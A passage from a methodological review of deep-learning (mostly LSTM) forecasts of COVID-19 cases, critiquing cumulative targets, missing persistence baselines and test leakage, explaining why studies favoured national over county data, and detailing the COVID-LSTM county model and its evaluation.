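The layout of the data probably encouraged the mistake of forecasting cumulative cases. Musulin, Baressi Šegota and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread*, attribute the popularity of the Johns Hopkins data partly to its convenient layout. Its national series are running totals, so a network trained on them unaltered would forecast cumulative cases. The World Health Organization's table, by contrast, had a column for new cases.

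The choice of target also makes studies hard to compare. In the tables of *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting*, the MAPE column shows less than 2 for an LSTM study of India, 0.27 for a study of 37 European countries, and 22 to 38 for the county forecasts by Lucas and colleagues. The county model was predicting new cases in a single week, up to four weeks ahead, which is far harder than predicting tomorrow's total, so its higher MAPE does not necessarily mean that it was a poor model.

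Some entries in the column are not percentage errors. The 0.998 given for a graph neural network (a network that passes information between linked places) is a correlation, where higher is better. The 99.91 to 99.99 given for another method is an R² expressed as a percentage.

### Three studies and what their errors amounted to

In one of the best-known early studies, Chimmula and Zhang trained an LSTM on Canadian data in 2020 and compared Canada's transmission rate with those of Italy and the United States. They predicted that the outbreak might end around June 2020. Chandra and colleagues call the forecast "somewhat close" because daily cases in Canada peaked on 2 May and then fell.

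That verdict is generous, because Canada still reported about 13,600 cases in June and 12,200 in July. In December it reported 203,000, more than four times as many as in April. The network had been trained on only the first part of one wave. A small error in forecasting next week's cases is also no reason to trust a forecast of when an outbreak will end, because the two tasks are very different.

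A much larger comparison from 2021 covered 171 countries. It compared an LSTM with ARIMA and two feedforward networks, one with a single hidden layer and one that could have several. The models trained on data from earlier in 2020 and were tested on the last 14 days of the year. The published table gives results for 15 countries, and the LSTM had the lowest MAPE in 11. ARIMA did best in France, and the single-layer network did best in Greece, South Korea and India.

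*Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting* cites this comparison in the LSTM's favour and lists the LSTM's MAPE as 0.27, which is the figure for Canada alone. Dividing the average errors by the percentage errors shows that the forecasts were of cumulative cases. For the United States, for example, the result is about 18.7 million cases. The table below compares the LSTM's average error with the number of new cases per day.

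| Country | LSTM's average error, in cases | Error as a share of the total | New cases per day, December 2020 | Error as a share of one day's new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,092 | 0.17% | 205,000 | 15% |
| Brazil | 14,348 | 0.19% | 43,000 | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 15,561 | 0.68% | 28,000 | 56% |
| Australia | 12 | 0.04% | 17 | 72% |
| Thailand | 202 | 3.4% | 102 | 199% |

Australia has the smallest percentage error on total cases, but only because it had few new cases at the time. An average error of 12 cases is large for a country with 17 new cases a day. Repeating the previous day's total would have given an error of about 0.06%, hardly worse than the LSTM's 0.04%. In the United States, an error of 15% of a day's new cases would be good.

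How good the LSTM's forecasts were depends on how far ahead it was forecasting, and the result for Thailand raises a doubt about how far ahead that was. Thailand had 224 cases in November and 3,155 in December. ARIMA and both feedforward networks missed the country's total by about 24% because they forecast that it would stay near its pre-outbreak level, while the LSTM missed by 3.4%.

A model given only past counts cannot anticipate an outbreak of that kind two weeks in advance. The most likely explanation is that the LSTM received each day's true count before forecasting the next day, while the other three models had to forecast all two weeks at once. If so, the LSTM had a much easier task, and its 11 wins are weak evidence that it was the better model.

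In the third study, the LSTM did worse than the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified variant with two gates instead of three and no separate cell state. Omran and colleagues used both to forecast confirmed cases and deaths in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, with data from 1 May to 6 December 2020. They scaled the counts to a common range, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. They tried layers of 10 to 500 units and different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting.

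In the first of two experiments, the best LSTM had one layer of 390 units and the best GRU had one layer of 360. The GRU had the lower error, with a MAPE of 0.47% in Egypt and 0.73% in Kuwait.

An LSTM layer of 390 units with one input has about 612,000 weights. The training data for one country covered about 176 days, so there were roughly 3,500 weights for every day. The GRU's win also means less than it seems to, because errors this small suggest that the target was the total number of cases one day ahead. Egypt reported about 280 new cases a day in November 2020, on a total of some 110,000. A persistence baseline, which repeats the previous day's total, would therefore have missed by about 0.25%, roughly half the GRU's error.

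### Short windows and short histories

Most of the models in *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting* used five past observations to predict the next day, and recurrent networks typically used five to seven. The paper expresses doubt that an LSTM has much advantage over a plain recurrent network on inputs this short, and calls it puzzling that so few researchers included the simpler network even as a benchmark.

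A five-day window has another drawback for forecasting new cases. Many places report fewer cases at weekends, and last Sunday's count is often the best guide to next Sunday's. A five-day window never includes the same day of the previous week, so the network has to infer from the pattern of the last few days that a weekend is coming. This hardly matters when the target is cumulative cases, because a weekend dip is too small to notice in a total of a million.

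Some researchers used longer inputs. Marzouk and colleagues used 20 days of data in a study of Egypt, where their LSTM did better than a feedforward network and a convolutional one (a network that slides small filters along the series). ArunKumar and colleagues used 30 days. Ma and colleagues chose 7 to 10 days by trial and error for four countries.

Ma and colleagues also used a Markov model, which estimates how likely one size of error is to follow another, to correct their plain LSTM's forecasts. The correction cut the average error by more than 75%, so the LSTM's errors must have followed a regular pattern, such as forecasts that were always a little low.

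Training periods were also often short, in some cases as little as two weeks. With a five-day window, 14 days of data provide nine training examples, fewer than the 12 weights of a single LSTM unit. Most of the studies also used only data from before 2021, so their networks had no data on how cases behave once much of the population is vaccinated.

### Comparisons without a baseline

Judging by the summaries in *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting*, only seven of the 16 LSTM studies in the first table compared the LSTM with a method other than a neural network. The rest compared networks with one another or made no comparison. None of the 16 summaries mentions the persistence baseline.

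Cheng and colleagues found 36 studies that tested machine learning against other methods, and machine learning won in 31 of them. This is the strongest general evidence in its favour, but the way they sorted the methods is questionable. They counted the "naive method", the usual name for persistence, as machine learning when it beat ARIMA and five kinds of averaging and smoothing in a study by Chaurasia and Pal. That study is one of the 31 wins, and the only one of the 36 comparisons that lists the naive method.

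Gutierrez, de Medrano and Aznarte took a harsher view of the field in *COVID-19 forecasting with deep learning: a distressing survey*. They screened 96 papers against criteria for defining the problem, handling the data, specifying the model and evaluating it. No paper met all the criteria, and only about a third met at least half. They blame the emergency for leading researchers to skip steps they would normally have taken. Another version of the survey, *General drawbacks in Deep Learning for COVID-19 Time Series Forecasting* (2021), adds that the lapses made the work harder to replicate.

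Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, rated 70% of their studies as high or very high in quality. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the standards differed. Cheng and colleagues gave points for clear aims, relevance to the topic and a stated data source, among other things. They checked whether a study compared its method with others, but not whether those others included a simple baseline or whether the target was cumulative. A paper could therefore score well even if a persistence forecast would have matched its error. Only 23 of the 136 studies published their code, and half did not describe how they had prepared the data, so readers often could not check.

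### Rankings that changed with the country and the date

The LSTM was not consistently the most accurate model. Istaiteh and colleagues compared four models on data from what *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting* calls 266 countries, a number that must include provinces or territories, and the convolutional network did best. Nabi and colleagues tested four networks on Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom, where a convolutional network again did best and the LSTM did worst. The LSTM beat the convolutional network in Moscow, as it had in Egypt. In Canada, Khennou and colleagues got the lowest error from a GRU, and in Morocco, Rguibi and colleagues found little difference between an LSTM and ARIMA.

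Accuracy depends on the period as well as the place. A model may forecast well in the first months of a pandemic and badly later, so a ranking of models from one summer is a poor guide to their accuracy the next winter.

Chandra and colleagues' work on India shows that even the method of choosing test days can reverse a ranking of models. They avoided the worst fault of the literature by forecasting daily new cases, which they smoothed over three days. Each model used six past values to predict the next four. They compared a plain LSTM of two 32-unit layers with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the input both forwards and backwards, and an encoder-decoder, which uses one LSTM to summarise the input and another to produce the forecast.

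They split the data in two ways. In the first, the models trained on data from 15 April 2020 to 15 May 2021 and forecast the following four months. In the second, they shuffled all the days and picked the test days at random. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), averaged over the four forecast steps and 30 training runs.

| Area | Test days | LSTM | Bidirectional | Encoder-decoder |
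|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Later dates | 35,540 | 37,948 | 62,595 |
| India | Random | 19,734 | 21,058 | 10,732 |
| Delhi | Later dates | 266 | 242 | 435 |
| Delhi | Random | 1,568 | 1,628 | 825 |
| Maharashtra | Later dates | 1,925 | 1,748 | 1,594 |
| Maharashtra | Random | 4,762 | 4,653 | 2,365 |

When the test days are chosen at random, the encoder-decoder has about half the error of the other two models everywhere, but it is the worst of the three for India and Delhi when the test days all come after the training data. The random test is misleading because the training data include days just before and after each test day, and a real forecaster has no data from after the day being forecast.

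The errors of the two tests are not comparable, because the random days include the peaks of both waves. The table also does not show whether any of these networks was useful, because it includes no other kind of model for comparison.

Chandra and colleagues also tried adding local data. When the plain LSTM received case counts from every state, its error for India as a whole on later dates fell from 35,540 to 13,325. But adding case counts from three neighbouring states raised its error for Delhi from 266 to 1,693 and barely changed its error for Maharashtra. These versions had one layer instead of two, so the extra data may not fully explain the changes. Still, the size of the national improvement suggests that national forecasters lost useful information when they added up the states' cases.

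### The case for the LSTM

Cumulative targets make percentage errors look small, but one-day-ahead forecasts can still be compared by their MAE or root mean squared error. Yesterday's total is already known, so a model that predicts 1,000 cases too few is wrong by 1,000 whether the target is the total or the new cases. Both measures therefore rank models in the same order on either target. If an LSTM beats ARIMA on these measures with the same data, test days and horizon, the comparison is valid.

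ArunKumar and colleagues compared LSTMs and GRUs with ARIMA and its seasonal version in ten heavily affected countries, using data from January 2020 to June 2021 and keeping the last 14 days for testing. They adjusted the number of layers and units and the learning rate for each country. The two recurrent networks usually had lower root mean squared error than the ARIMA models, though for total cases in the United States, the GRU had the lowest error.

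Ten studies in Cheng and colleagues' table include both an LSTM and ARIMA as separate models. An LSTM or a close variant came first in six, once together with the GRU. An improved version of ARIMA came first in one, and other methods came first in the remaining three. The six include the 171-country comparison, which may not have been fair, but even without it the LSTM has a better record than ARIMA.

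That record probably overstates the LSTM's advantage somewhat. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Researchers who propose a network also tend to put more effort into tuning it than into tuning the method they hope to beat. And ARIMA fitted to one country's series is a fairly weak baseline during an epidemic, when growth can turn into decline within days. The evidence supports the claim that a well-tuned LSTM often forecast national totals days or weeks ahead more accurately than ARIMA did, but not the near-perfect accuracy that errors below 1% suggested.

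Despite its criticisms, *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting* lists ease of use among deep learning's main advantages. That ease may also explain many of the faults, since a method that takes little time or expertise to apply attracts people who have never evaluated a forecast.

### The same practice in 2025

These habits continued after the emergency. Mahmud et al. (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, used daily figures for the whole of Malaysia from 4 January to 18 September 2021. They trained their models on the first 180 days, used the next 39 for validation and the last 39 for testing, and forecast the final week. They predicted daily cases, recoveries and deaths, which are better targets than running totals.

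The LSTM had one layer of 200 units, or about 162,000 weights with one input variable. The paper's text gives the input window as ten days, but its table of settings lists a sequence length of one. If the table is right, the network processed each day separately, without a sequence of earlier days to draw on.

The study also includes a hybrid model, in which an LSTM learns to predict ARIMA's errors and the predicted error is added to ARIMA's forecast. The study compares the hybrid with ARIMA alone and the LSTM alone, but not with a persistence baseline.

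Mahmud et al. conclude that the hybrid was the most accurate model and that ARIMA performed poorly, but their MAPEs for cases were 6.43% and 6.55%. That difference is far too small to show which model is more accurate when the test covers one country and one short period. For recoveries, adding the network reduced the root mean squared error by only 0.29, from 1,993.60 to 1,993.31.

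## Why researchers stayed with whole countries

Lucas and colleagues suggested in a single sentence that sparse data, irregular reporting and preprocessing were "likely" the reasons many researchers had not used LSTMs below the national level. They did not count studies, and the only paper they cited in support was the one that introduced DeepCOVID. All three difficulties were real, but it is much less clear whether researchers chose whole countries because of them, and some more ordinary explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

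### The sources behind the conjecture

DeepCOVID's developers had trouble with their data. A later survey by Rodríguez and colleagues, who include four of those developers, summarizes the problems as delays, interruptions in reporting and inconsistent definitions. DeepCOVID is odd evidence for why researchers stayed with whole countries, though, because it was not an LSTM and its developers had already gone below the national level to forecast US states.

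When reporting is delayed, today's count includes people who tested positive last week. When it is interrupted, the data show a gap and then a spike as the missing cases arrive. A new case definition can raise the count even if infections haven't risen, for example when a state starts counting positive rapid tests as well as laboratory tests. These problems can distort national totals too. They are good reasons to distrust a forecast, but they aren't evidence that researchers chose to forecast whole countries because of them.

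Lucas and colleagues also cite six works as examples of national LSTM forecasts, but one of them introduced SuEIR, which is a compartmental model that allows for unreported infections, not an LSTM. They describe it correctly earlier in the same paper. The mistake may have arisen because SuEIR's developers used machine learning to fit its four parameters. The developers also forecast individual states.

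The other five include a comparison of deep learning methods by Zeroual and colleagues, a paper by Bandyopadhyay and Dutta, and Chimmula and Zhang's forecast for Canada. Musulin and colleagues date the Canadian training data to no later than 31 March 2020. In *Neural Network Based Country Wise Risk Prediction of COVID-19* (2020), Pal, Sekh and colleagues built a separate LSTM for each of 180 countries. According to the overview *Artificial Intelligence for Forecasting the Prevalence of COVID-19 Pandemic*, Gautam trained an LSTM on data from the United States and Italy, which had early outbreaks, and reused it for France, Germany, India, Brazil and Nepal.

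At least two of these studies were short of data even for whole countries. Pal and colleagues name their small dataset as a main challenge, since the records covered less than a year. Gautam's method borrows from countries with longer records to make up for a short national one.

Some LSTM studies that Lucas and colleagues do not mention also made forecasts for areas smaller than a country. *Examining Deep Learning Models with Multiple Data Sources for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Wang, Adiga and colleagues, 2020) cites forecasts by Arora and colleagues for 32 Indian states and union territories. But many of these areas are as populous as countries, so the main thing to explain is why there were so few forecasts for counties, districts and towns.

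### What "sparse" means here

Lucas and colleagues attribute the lack of small-area LSTMs to sparse data, just after arguing that the millions of COVID-19 cases had ended data scarcity. Both claims can be true if "sparse" refers to zeros in the data for small areas. Later in the paper, they define sparser data as data with more zeros and say that an LSTM would have more difficulty learning from it.

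The two works they cite for that last claim are not about disease. One is on training sparse recurrent networks, which have most of their connections removed. The other uses an LSTM to classify body movements from sparse data. The claim is reasonable, but the argument for it has to come from the statistics of small counts.

### How noise grows as areas shrink

Suppose that an area has a steady average of $\lambda$ cases a day and that each case occurs independently of the others. The daily count then follows a Poisson distribution, for which

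$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{no cases}) = e^{-\lambda}$$

The first formula gives the typical size of the random variation as a share of the average. For a week, $7\lambda$ replaces $\lambda$.

| Average cases per day | Random variation, daily | Days with no cases | Random variation, weekly | Weeks with no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
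| 50,000 | 0.45% | none | 0.17% | none |
| 400 | 5% | none | 1.9% | none |
| 4 | 50% | 1.8% | 19% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 141% | 61% | 53% | 3% |

No model can predict this variation. Someone who knew that a county averaged four cases a day, and forecast four every day, would still miss by about 1.6 cases on average, or 39%. Real counts vary even more, because infections come in clusters. One outbreak in a care home can produce thirty cases in a place that usually has one.

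During the worst of the pandemic, most US counties were above the bottom of this table. The median county has about 26,000 people. At the national rate of December 2020, about 205,000 cases a day, it would have had 16 cases a day, with random variation of 25% in the daily count and 9% in the weekly count. At the June 2020 rate, about 28,000 national cases a day, it would have had around two a day and none on one day in nine. The problem of small counts was therefore worst in the spring and summer of 2020, when researchers were writing the first LSTM papers, and much milder by the end of the year.

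Zeros cause extra trouble for a neural network. A run of zeros is the same input whether the next case is a day or two months away, and a zero may also mean that nobody reported. Lucas and colleagues avoided both problems by discarding training examples with empty weeks, but this rule excludes many examples from small counties. With their ten-week window, an example needs eleven consecutive weeks with cases. If a county averages two cases a week, 86% of its weeks have at least one, but only about 20% of its eleven-week stretches have no empty week. At an average of one case a week, fewer than 1% do. Their smoothing of the counts saves some of these examples by spreading each case over several days. Even so, the smallest counties contribute little to training, although the model must later forecast for them.

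### Irregular reporting

National case counts have very little random variation, but their reporting errors can be large. Lucas and colleagues give the example of daily new cases in the US, which fell from 240,000 on December 23, 2020, to below 100,000 on the 25th. They were back at 240,000 on the 31st and dropped by 90,000 the next day. By the Poisson formula, the standard deviation at 240,000 cases is only about 490, so the Christmas drop was more than 280 times the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Reported cases fell because test sites and health departments had closed for the holiday.

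Reporting errors are worse for small areas when they occur independently in each place, because they mostly cancel out when counties are added together. If 3,100 counties of equal size had unrelated errors of the same typical size, the percentage error in the national total would be about 56 times smaller than in a single county. Weekends and holidays affect reporting in almost every county at once, so adding the counties together doesn't remove the distortion.

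A late batch of results distorts a county's count far more than a country's. If a laboratory finds 100 old positive tests and reports them all today, a national count of 50,000 rises by 0.2%, but a county that normally reports four cases appears to have 104. An LSTM with a short window would treat the jump as the start of an explosive outbreak and the drop a few days later as its sudden end.

Lucas and colleagues found that the Johns Hopkins county data showed no cases in 23 Utah counties from April 2020 to July 2021, even though three of them, Cache, Washington and Weber, have more than 100,000 people each. The paper gives no specific cause, but the way Utah reports its data almost certainly explains the zeros. The state groups many of its counties into health districts, and the Johns Hopkins file has separate rows for six of these, such as Bear River, which includes Cache, and Weber-Morgan.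 The six districts cover 22 counties, close to the 23 that Lucas and colleagues counted. The cases were in the district rows, so a program that keeps only rows with a county code would discard them and leave the zeros.

Every county in Nebraska also showed zero cases in June and July 2021, which is not credible for a whole state. Lucas and colleagues trained and tested on earlier data, so this gap could not have affected their results, but it would have ruined the forecasts of anyone running a county model that summer.

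They also measured how much reporting noise might matter. When they scored their one-week forecasts against smoothed counts instead of raw ones, the average error fell by 28%, from 87 cases per county to 63. At four weeks it fell by only 9%. The whole 28% shouldn't be attributed to bad reporting, because smoothing also makes the target easier to predict. If each smoothed value averages the current day with the six before it, about 43% of next week's smoothed figure comes from this week's cases, which the forecaster already knows.

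### Counts that change later

Health departments also revise counts they have already published, and Rodríguez and colleagues associate large revisions with worse forecasts. A researcher who downloads the data months later gets the corrected counts, but forecasters at the time had only the first version, in which the last few days, the most useful ones for an LSTM, were the least complete. A model can therefore look better in a paper than it would have been in use.

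Some revisions change only subnational case counts. Suppose a county has recorded 1,250 cases and then moves 20 of them to the neighbouring county, where those patients live, so its total drops to 1,230. If it records fewer than 20 new cases that day, its daily count is negative, and the usual step of taking logarithms fails. The neighbouring county's daily count is 20 too high. The national total does not change, so a national forecaster would not see the revision.

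National data had serious faults too. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting delays*, found substantial delays in the published data from the first wave, and they call such delays a widely neglected factor in COVID-19 forecasts. If they are right, many researchers who forecast national totals overlooked irregularities in their data, so they probably did not choose national data to avoid them.

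### The work of preparing a county file

A national forecaster could take one row of the Johns Hopkins file, subtract each day's total from the next day's to get daily counts, and start training. A forecaster using the same source for counties had to make more decisions.

| Step | One country | US counties |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right rows | Pick one name from a list | Match county codes across files, and decide what to do with health districts and cases that have no county |
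| Compute new cases | Subtract each total from the next | The same, then deal with negative counts |
| Interpret zeros | Rarely necessary | Decide whether each one means no cases or no report |
| Put counts on one scale | Divide by a single number | Find a scale that suits both Los Angeles and a county of a few hundred people |
| Add other inputs | Use a national figure, or none | Find movement, weather or testing data for every county |

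Most of these steps need to be programmed only once. Code that loops over 180 countries can also loop over 3,100 counties. The final row takes the most work, but it is optional. Lucas and colleagues derived only two of their ten inputs from case counts. The rest came from Facebook's data on movement and friendships and from temperatures averaged over the populated parts of each county. Wang and colleagues gave their county models only cases, deaths and the growth rates of both, leaving out the testing data that they used for states.

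Checking the results is harder to automate. Looking at one national curve takes a minute, and a strange value is obvious. At a minute each, 3,100 county curves would take more than 50 hours, and new data arrive every day. According to Lucas and colleagues, researchers at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub put a lot of effort into software that detects anomalies, but it did not consistently improve on human judgement. Preprocessing well therefore took a lot of work. This would have been less of a deterrent to researchers willing to use the data unprocessed, and the quality of the national studies suggests that many would have done so.

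### Simpler explanations

One simpler explanation is that national data came ready to use. Pal and colleagues worked from a public file that listed confirmed cases, recoveries and deaths by country and date. They needed all three to label each country as high risk, medium risk or recovering. The Johns Hopkins time series for US counties had cases and deaths but no recoveries, so they could not have used it for the same project.

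Researchers studying countries other than the United States often had less choice of data. Norlund and colleagues report that the availability and quality of data varied widely between regions and were a particular problem in low- and middle-income countries. Someone studying Egypt or Morocco could easily download the national series but might have had no comparable file for provinces or cities. This is probably the best explanation for the many studies of single countries with limited public data. It doesn't explain why researchers studying the United States stayed with national data, because the county file was in the same repository.

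Researchers may also have been trying to answer national questions. National governments closed borders, ordered lockdowns and bought vaccines. The *Early survey with bibliometric analysis on machine learning approaches* lists the stated benefits of several early studies, most of which concern a single country's decision-makers. For example, an LSTM forecast for Iran was meant to help policymakers allocate medical resources, and one for Canada was meant to help them monitor and reduce transmission.

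These statements are weak evidence of a motive, since an author can easily add one after choosing the data. They also don't always match the forecast. A ministry can use a national total to estimate how many ventilators the country may need, but not to decide which cities to send them to. Pal and colleagues write that forecasts for specific locations help to limit spread within communities, but they forecast whole countries. The need for local forecasts was plain in the United States. Lucas and colleagues mention about 36,000 municipalities and townships and 13,506 school districts there, many with their own policies.

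Researchers' habit of fitting a separate model to each series may have mattered more. Pal and colleagues argue that a generic tool may not suit every country because the trends differ, so they designed a network for each one. An automated search tried 300 designs per country, or 54,000 for 180 countries, and kept the one with the lowest error on each country's final 25 days. The same procedure would need about 930,000 candidate networks for US counties.

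It would also have been a bad idea, because even the national series were short for such large networks. They ran from 22 January to 2 August 2020, which left 169 days for training once the last 25 were set aside. Pal and colleagues call their networks shallow, but the one the search selected for the United States had three layers of 171 units, or roughly 590,000 weights by the formula for LSTMs. They then reported the error on the same 25 days that had guided the search, so they had no independent test. A forecaster who works this way has good reason to avoid places with noisier data, but the method is as much at fault as the data.

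Speed was probably a factor too. A national series let researchers publish while the outbreak they were forecasting was still under way, which was a strong incentive for authors and journals during an emergency. The journal received Pal and colleagues' manuscript on 11 August 2020, nine days after the last observation in their data, and accepted it a month later. In their county study, Lucas and colleagues used data up to 20 February 2021 and were still revising the text that September. Two papers can't establish a pattern, and the county study was also more ambitious in other ways.

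### Did small areas really have too little data?

The sparsity argument depends on there being less to learn from once a country is divided into counties, which is true when each county has its own model but not in pooled training. The county data contain everything in the national data, because the county counts and the unassigned cases add up to the national total, and they also show where the cases were. A researcher who finds the county data too noisy can add them up to get the national series.

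Wang and colleagues' study lets us test the argument at three scales. Three of the researchers had earlier built the DEFSI system for county influenza forecasts. The team used 25 weekly counts of new cases, from 7 March to 22 August 2020, for each of eight countries, all 50 US states and 2,952 counties. With the study's three-week input window, each series provides 22 one-week-ahead examples, for a total of 176 for the countries, 1,100 for the states and almost 65,000 for the counties.

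For each area, they trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to forecast one to four weeks ahead. They also included the persistence baseline, which assumes no change. The next table shows the LSTMs' root mean squared error, averaged over three versions of the model, divided by the baseline's. A value above 1 means the LSTMs did worse than the baseline.

| Area | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
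|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| US states | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| US counties | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The LSTMs did worse than persistence everywhere, and by about as much for countries as for counties. If small counts had been the main obstacle, the bottom row, for counties, should have been clearly the worst. Root mean squared error mostly reflects the largest areas, so it could hide failures in small counties, but percentage errors don't show a larger disadvantage for counties either. At one week, the LSTMs' MAPE was 43% for countries, against 20% for persistence, and 94% for counties, against 75%. Counties were harder to forecast for both methods, but the LSTMs came closer to persistence there.

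Data at all three scales covered only a short period. The earliest forecasts used 11 weeks of data, which provide eight training examples per area. Wang and colleagues call data with too few time steps "sparse" and warn that a model trained on one region is very likely to overfit, especially where the epidemic arrived late. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues' national forecasts for Iran had the same shortage. The early survey lists their root mean squared error as 27.2 for the LSTM and 7.6 for linear regression.

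Wang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by pooling counties by state, or into 50 clusters with similar epidemic curves, and training a plain recurrent network on each group. A cluster had 59 counties on average, so the earliest forecasts had about 470 training examples instead of eight. On average, the pooled networks were less accurate than separate networks for each county, despite the large improvement expected from pooled training. Their root mean squared error was 7–15% higher, and their one-week MAPE was 140% instead of 84%.

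That average covers four ways of grouping. Pooling by state gave the best results of any of these networks at one and two weeks, and clustering by the shape of the curves gave the best at three and four. Two other clustering methods did badly enough to pull the average down. So pooling could overcome the shortage of examples, but only with suitable groups. The experiment did not include a recurrent network trained on all the counties at once, which Lucas and colleagues later built.

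One result does support the idea that low counts put researchers off LSTMs. Simple autoregressive models, both separate and pooled, had the lowest error in more counties than neural networks did, and Wang and colleagues observe that these simple models performed well where case numbers were small. Such places have little pattern for a complex model to find, so researchers had reason to expect no benefit from an LSTM in a small county, but this doesn't explain why they would forecast the whole country instead.

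Training one model on data pooled from many places was already a known approach in the spring of 2020. Musulin and colleagues describe a study by Yudistira, who trained one LSTM on 100 countries, provinces and states with data up to 1 May 2020 and validated it on four other countries. Later work suggests that models can forecast a disease even without past data on it. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026) describes deep learning models that forecast COVID-19 cases after training only on data available before 2020. Those trained purely on simulated epidemics forecast well, and adding real records of other diseases improved them. The obstacle was the number of training examples, and there were ways to get more, although few people in 2020 had a suitable collection of simulations.

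Researchers seldom explain in the national papers why they chose a country over a county, which would be the best evidence of their motives. Pal and colleagues mention small and uncertain data, but as a reason for designing a separate network for each country. The direct evidence on sparsity comes from researchers who modeled counties anyway and partly overcame the difficulty. Irregular reporting is well documented, but there is no evidence that it influenced the choice of scale. The claim that preprocessing kept researchers at the national scale rests almost entirely on the word of Lucas and colleagues, who had done that work themselves. The methods sections do show that researchers used ready-made national files and trained a separate model for each series. Together these practices probably account for more of the national studies than sparsity does, because a researcher who downloads a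 table of countries and plans to train one network per row has settled on the national scale before finding out how noisy county data can be.

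## The first LSTM forecasts for counties

A few researchers did work with the county data, the first of them within months of the outbreak. Doe, Seekins and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive County Level COVID-19 Forecast Models*, adapted an LSTM designed for influenza and found that it forecast COVID-19 poorly. They named the lack of data as the main difficulty. They also trained an LSTM on national cases and converted its output into a forecast for each county. These forecasts were worst in small or isolated areas, probably because a place the virus has barely reached doesn't follow the national curve.

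*condLSTM-Q*, an LSTM that forecast deaths by county, was fixed in design in June 2020 and after that was only retrained on new data. Facebook's AI researchers built a recurrent network to forecast cases by county. The most thorough test came in 2021, when Lucas and colleagues tested their model, COVID-LSTM.

### What COVID-LSTM takes in

The model receives ten numbers per county for each week.

| Source | Inputs |
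|---|---|
| Case counts | New cases; monthly average of cumulative cases |
| Facebook movement data | Share of people who stayed within a small area all day; movement compared with February 2020; the rate of change of each |
| Facebook friendships combined with case counts | Monthly average of Social Proximity to Cases; its weekly change |
| Weather | Average minimum temperature; average maximum temperature |

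A county's own history gives no warning of an outbreak in the next county. Social Proximity to Cases is supposed to provide one. It is an average of the case rates in all other counties, and counties with closer ties on Facebook count for more. The strength of the tie between counties $i$ and $j$ is the number of friendships between them, $F_{i,j}$, divided by the number that would exist if every user in one were friends with every user in the other:

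$$SC_{i,j} = \frac{F_{i,j}}{U_i \times U_j}$$

Here $U_i$ and $U_j$ are the numbers of Facebook users. If $r_{j,t}$ is the number of cases per 10,000 people in county $j$ in week $t$, then

$$SPC_{i,t} = \sum_{j} r_{j,t} \times \frac{SC_{i,j}}{\sum_{h} SC_{i,h}}$$

where both sums run over all the other counties.

Suppose there are only three counties. A has 10,000 users, B has 100,000 and C has 20,000. There are 1,000,000 friendships between A and B, and 50,000 between A and C. The tie between A and B is 1,000,000 / (10,000 × 100,000) = 0.001, and the tie between A and C is 50,000 / (10,000 × 20,000) = 0.00025. B's share of A's total ties is 0.8 and C's is 0.2. If B has 20 cases per 10,000 people and C has 60, A's proximity to cases is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28. If C's rate climbs to 90 the next week, A's proximity rises to 34, even if A has had no cases.

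People in A have 20 times as many friends in B as in C, but B's weight is only four times C's because the formula divides by the number of users in B. Weighting by the number of friends would give A a proximity to cases of about 22 instead of 28. The weights always add up to 1, so if A had a tenth as many friendships with each county, its proximity to cases would still be 28, although far fewer infected visitors would probably reach it.

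### The network and its training

The inputs for the current week and the previous nine pass through two LSTM layers of 64 units each, then an ordinary layer of 32 units, which feeds a single output.

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First LSTM layer | 4 × 64 × (10 + 64 + 1) | 19,200 |
| Second LSTM layer | 4 × 64 × (64 + 64 + 1) | 33,024 |
| Ordinary layer | 32 × (64 + 1) | 2,080 |
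| Output | 32 + 1 | 33 |
| Total | | 54,337 |

All the counties together supply roughly 60,000 examples for the first test forecast, slightly more than one per weight. That count assumes that every county reported cases every week. The true number was lower because the team left out examples with an empty week, and four-week forecasts had three fewer examples per county. But the team trained on all the data up to each forecast date, so the number of examples grew during the test. By mid-February 2021 it had nearly doubled, to about 110,000 on the same assumption.

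Training begins from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different forecasts. Lucas and colleagues trained ten identical networks and used the median of their forecasts. Each network went through the data 15 times, and they kept its version with the lowest training error. This selection does not protect against overfitting, because an overfitted network also has a low training error. The short training and the median probably did more to limit overfitting.

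Each network has only one output, so it can't forecast all four weeks at once. The iterative method would need forecasts of movement and temperature as well as cases. The team most likely trained a separate set of networks for each horizon.

### The 17-week test

The test ran from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021 and covered a steep rise, the holiday peak and the decline. Lucas and colleagues compared their model with the persistence baseline, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's median ensemble and four individual models. The table gives the MAE in cases per county per week. At the national rate of December 2020, an average county had about 460 new cases a week.

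| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 87 | 111 | 121 | 133 |
| Hub ensemble | 79 | 122 | 155 | 183 |
| Persistence baseline | 91 | 140 | 180 | 215 |
| Facebook's recurrent network | 98 | 157 | 192 | 213 |
| Google and Harvard's model | 136 | 201 | 260 | 321 |
| University of Massachusetts model | 458 | 711 | 962 | 1,307 |
| Carnegie Mellon's autoregressive model | 811 | 1,235 | 1,531 | 1,706 |

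COVID-LSTM did 11% worse than the ensemble when forecasting one week ahead, but 9%, 22% and 27% better at two, three and four weeks. Its advantage over persistence grew from 4% at one week to 38% at four, because the error of persistence more than doubled while the LSTM's rose by half.

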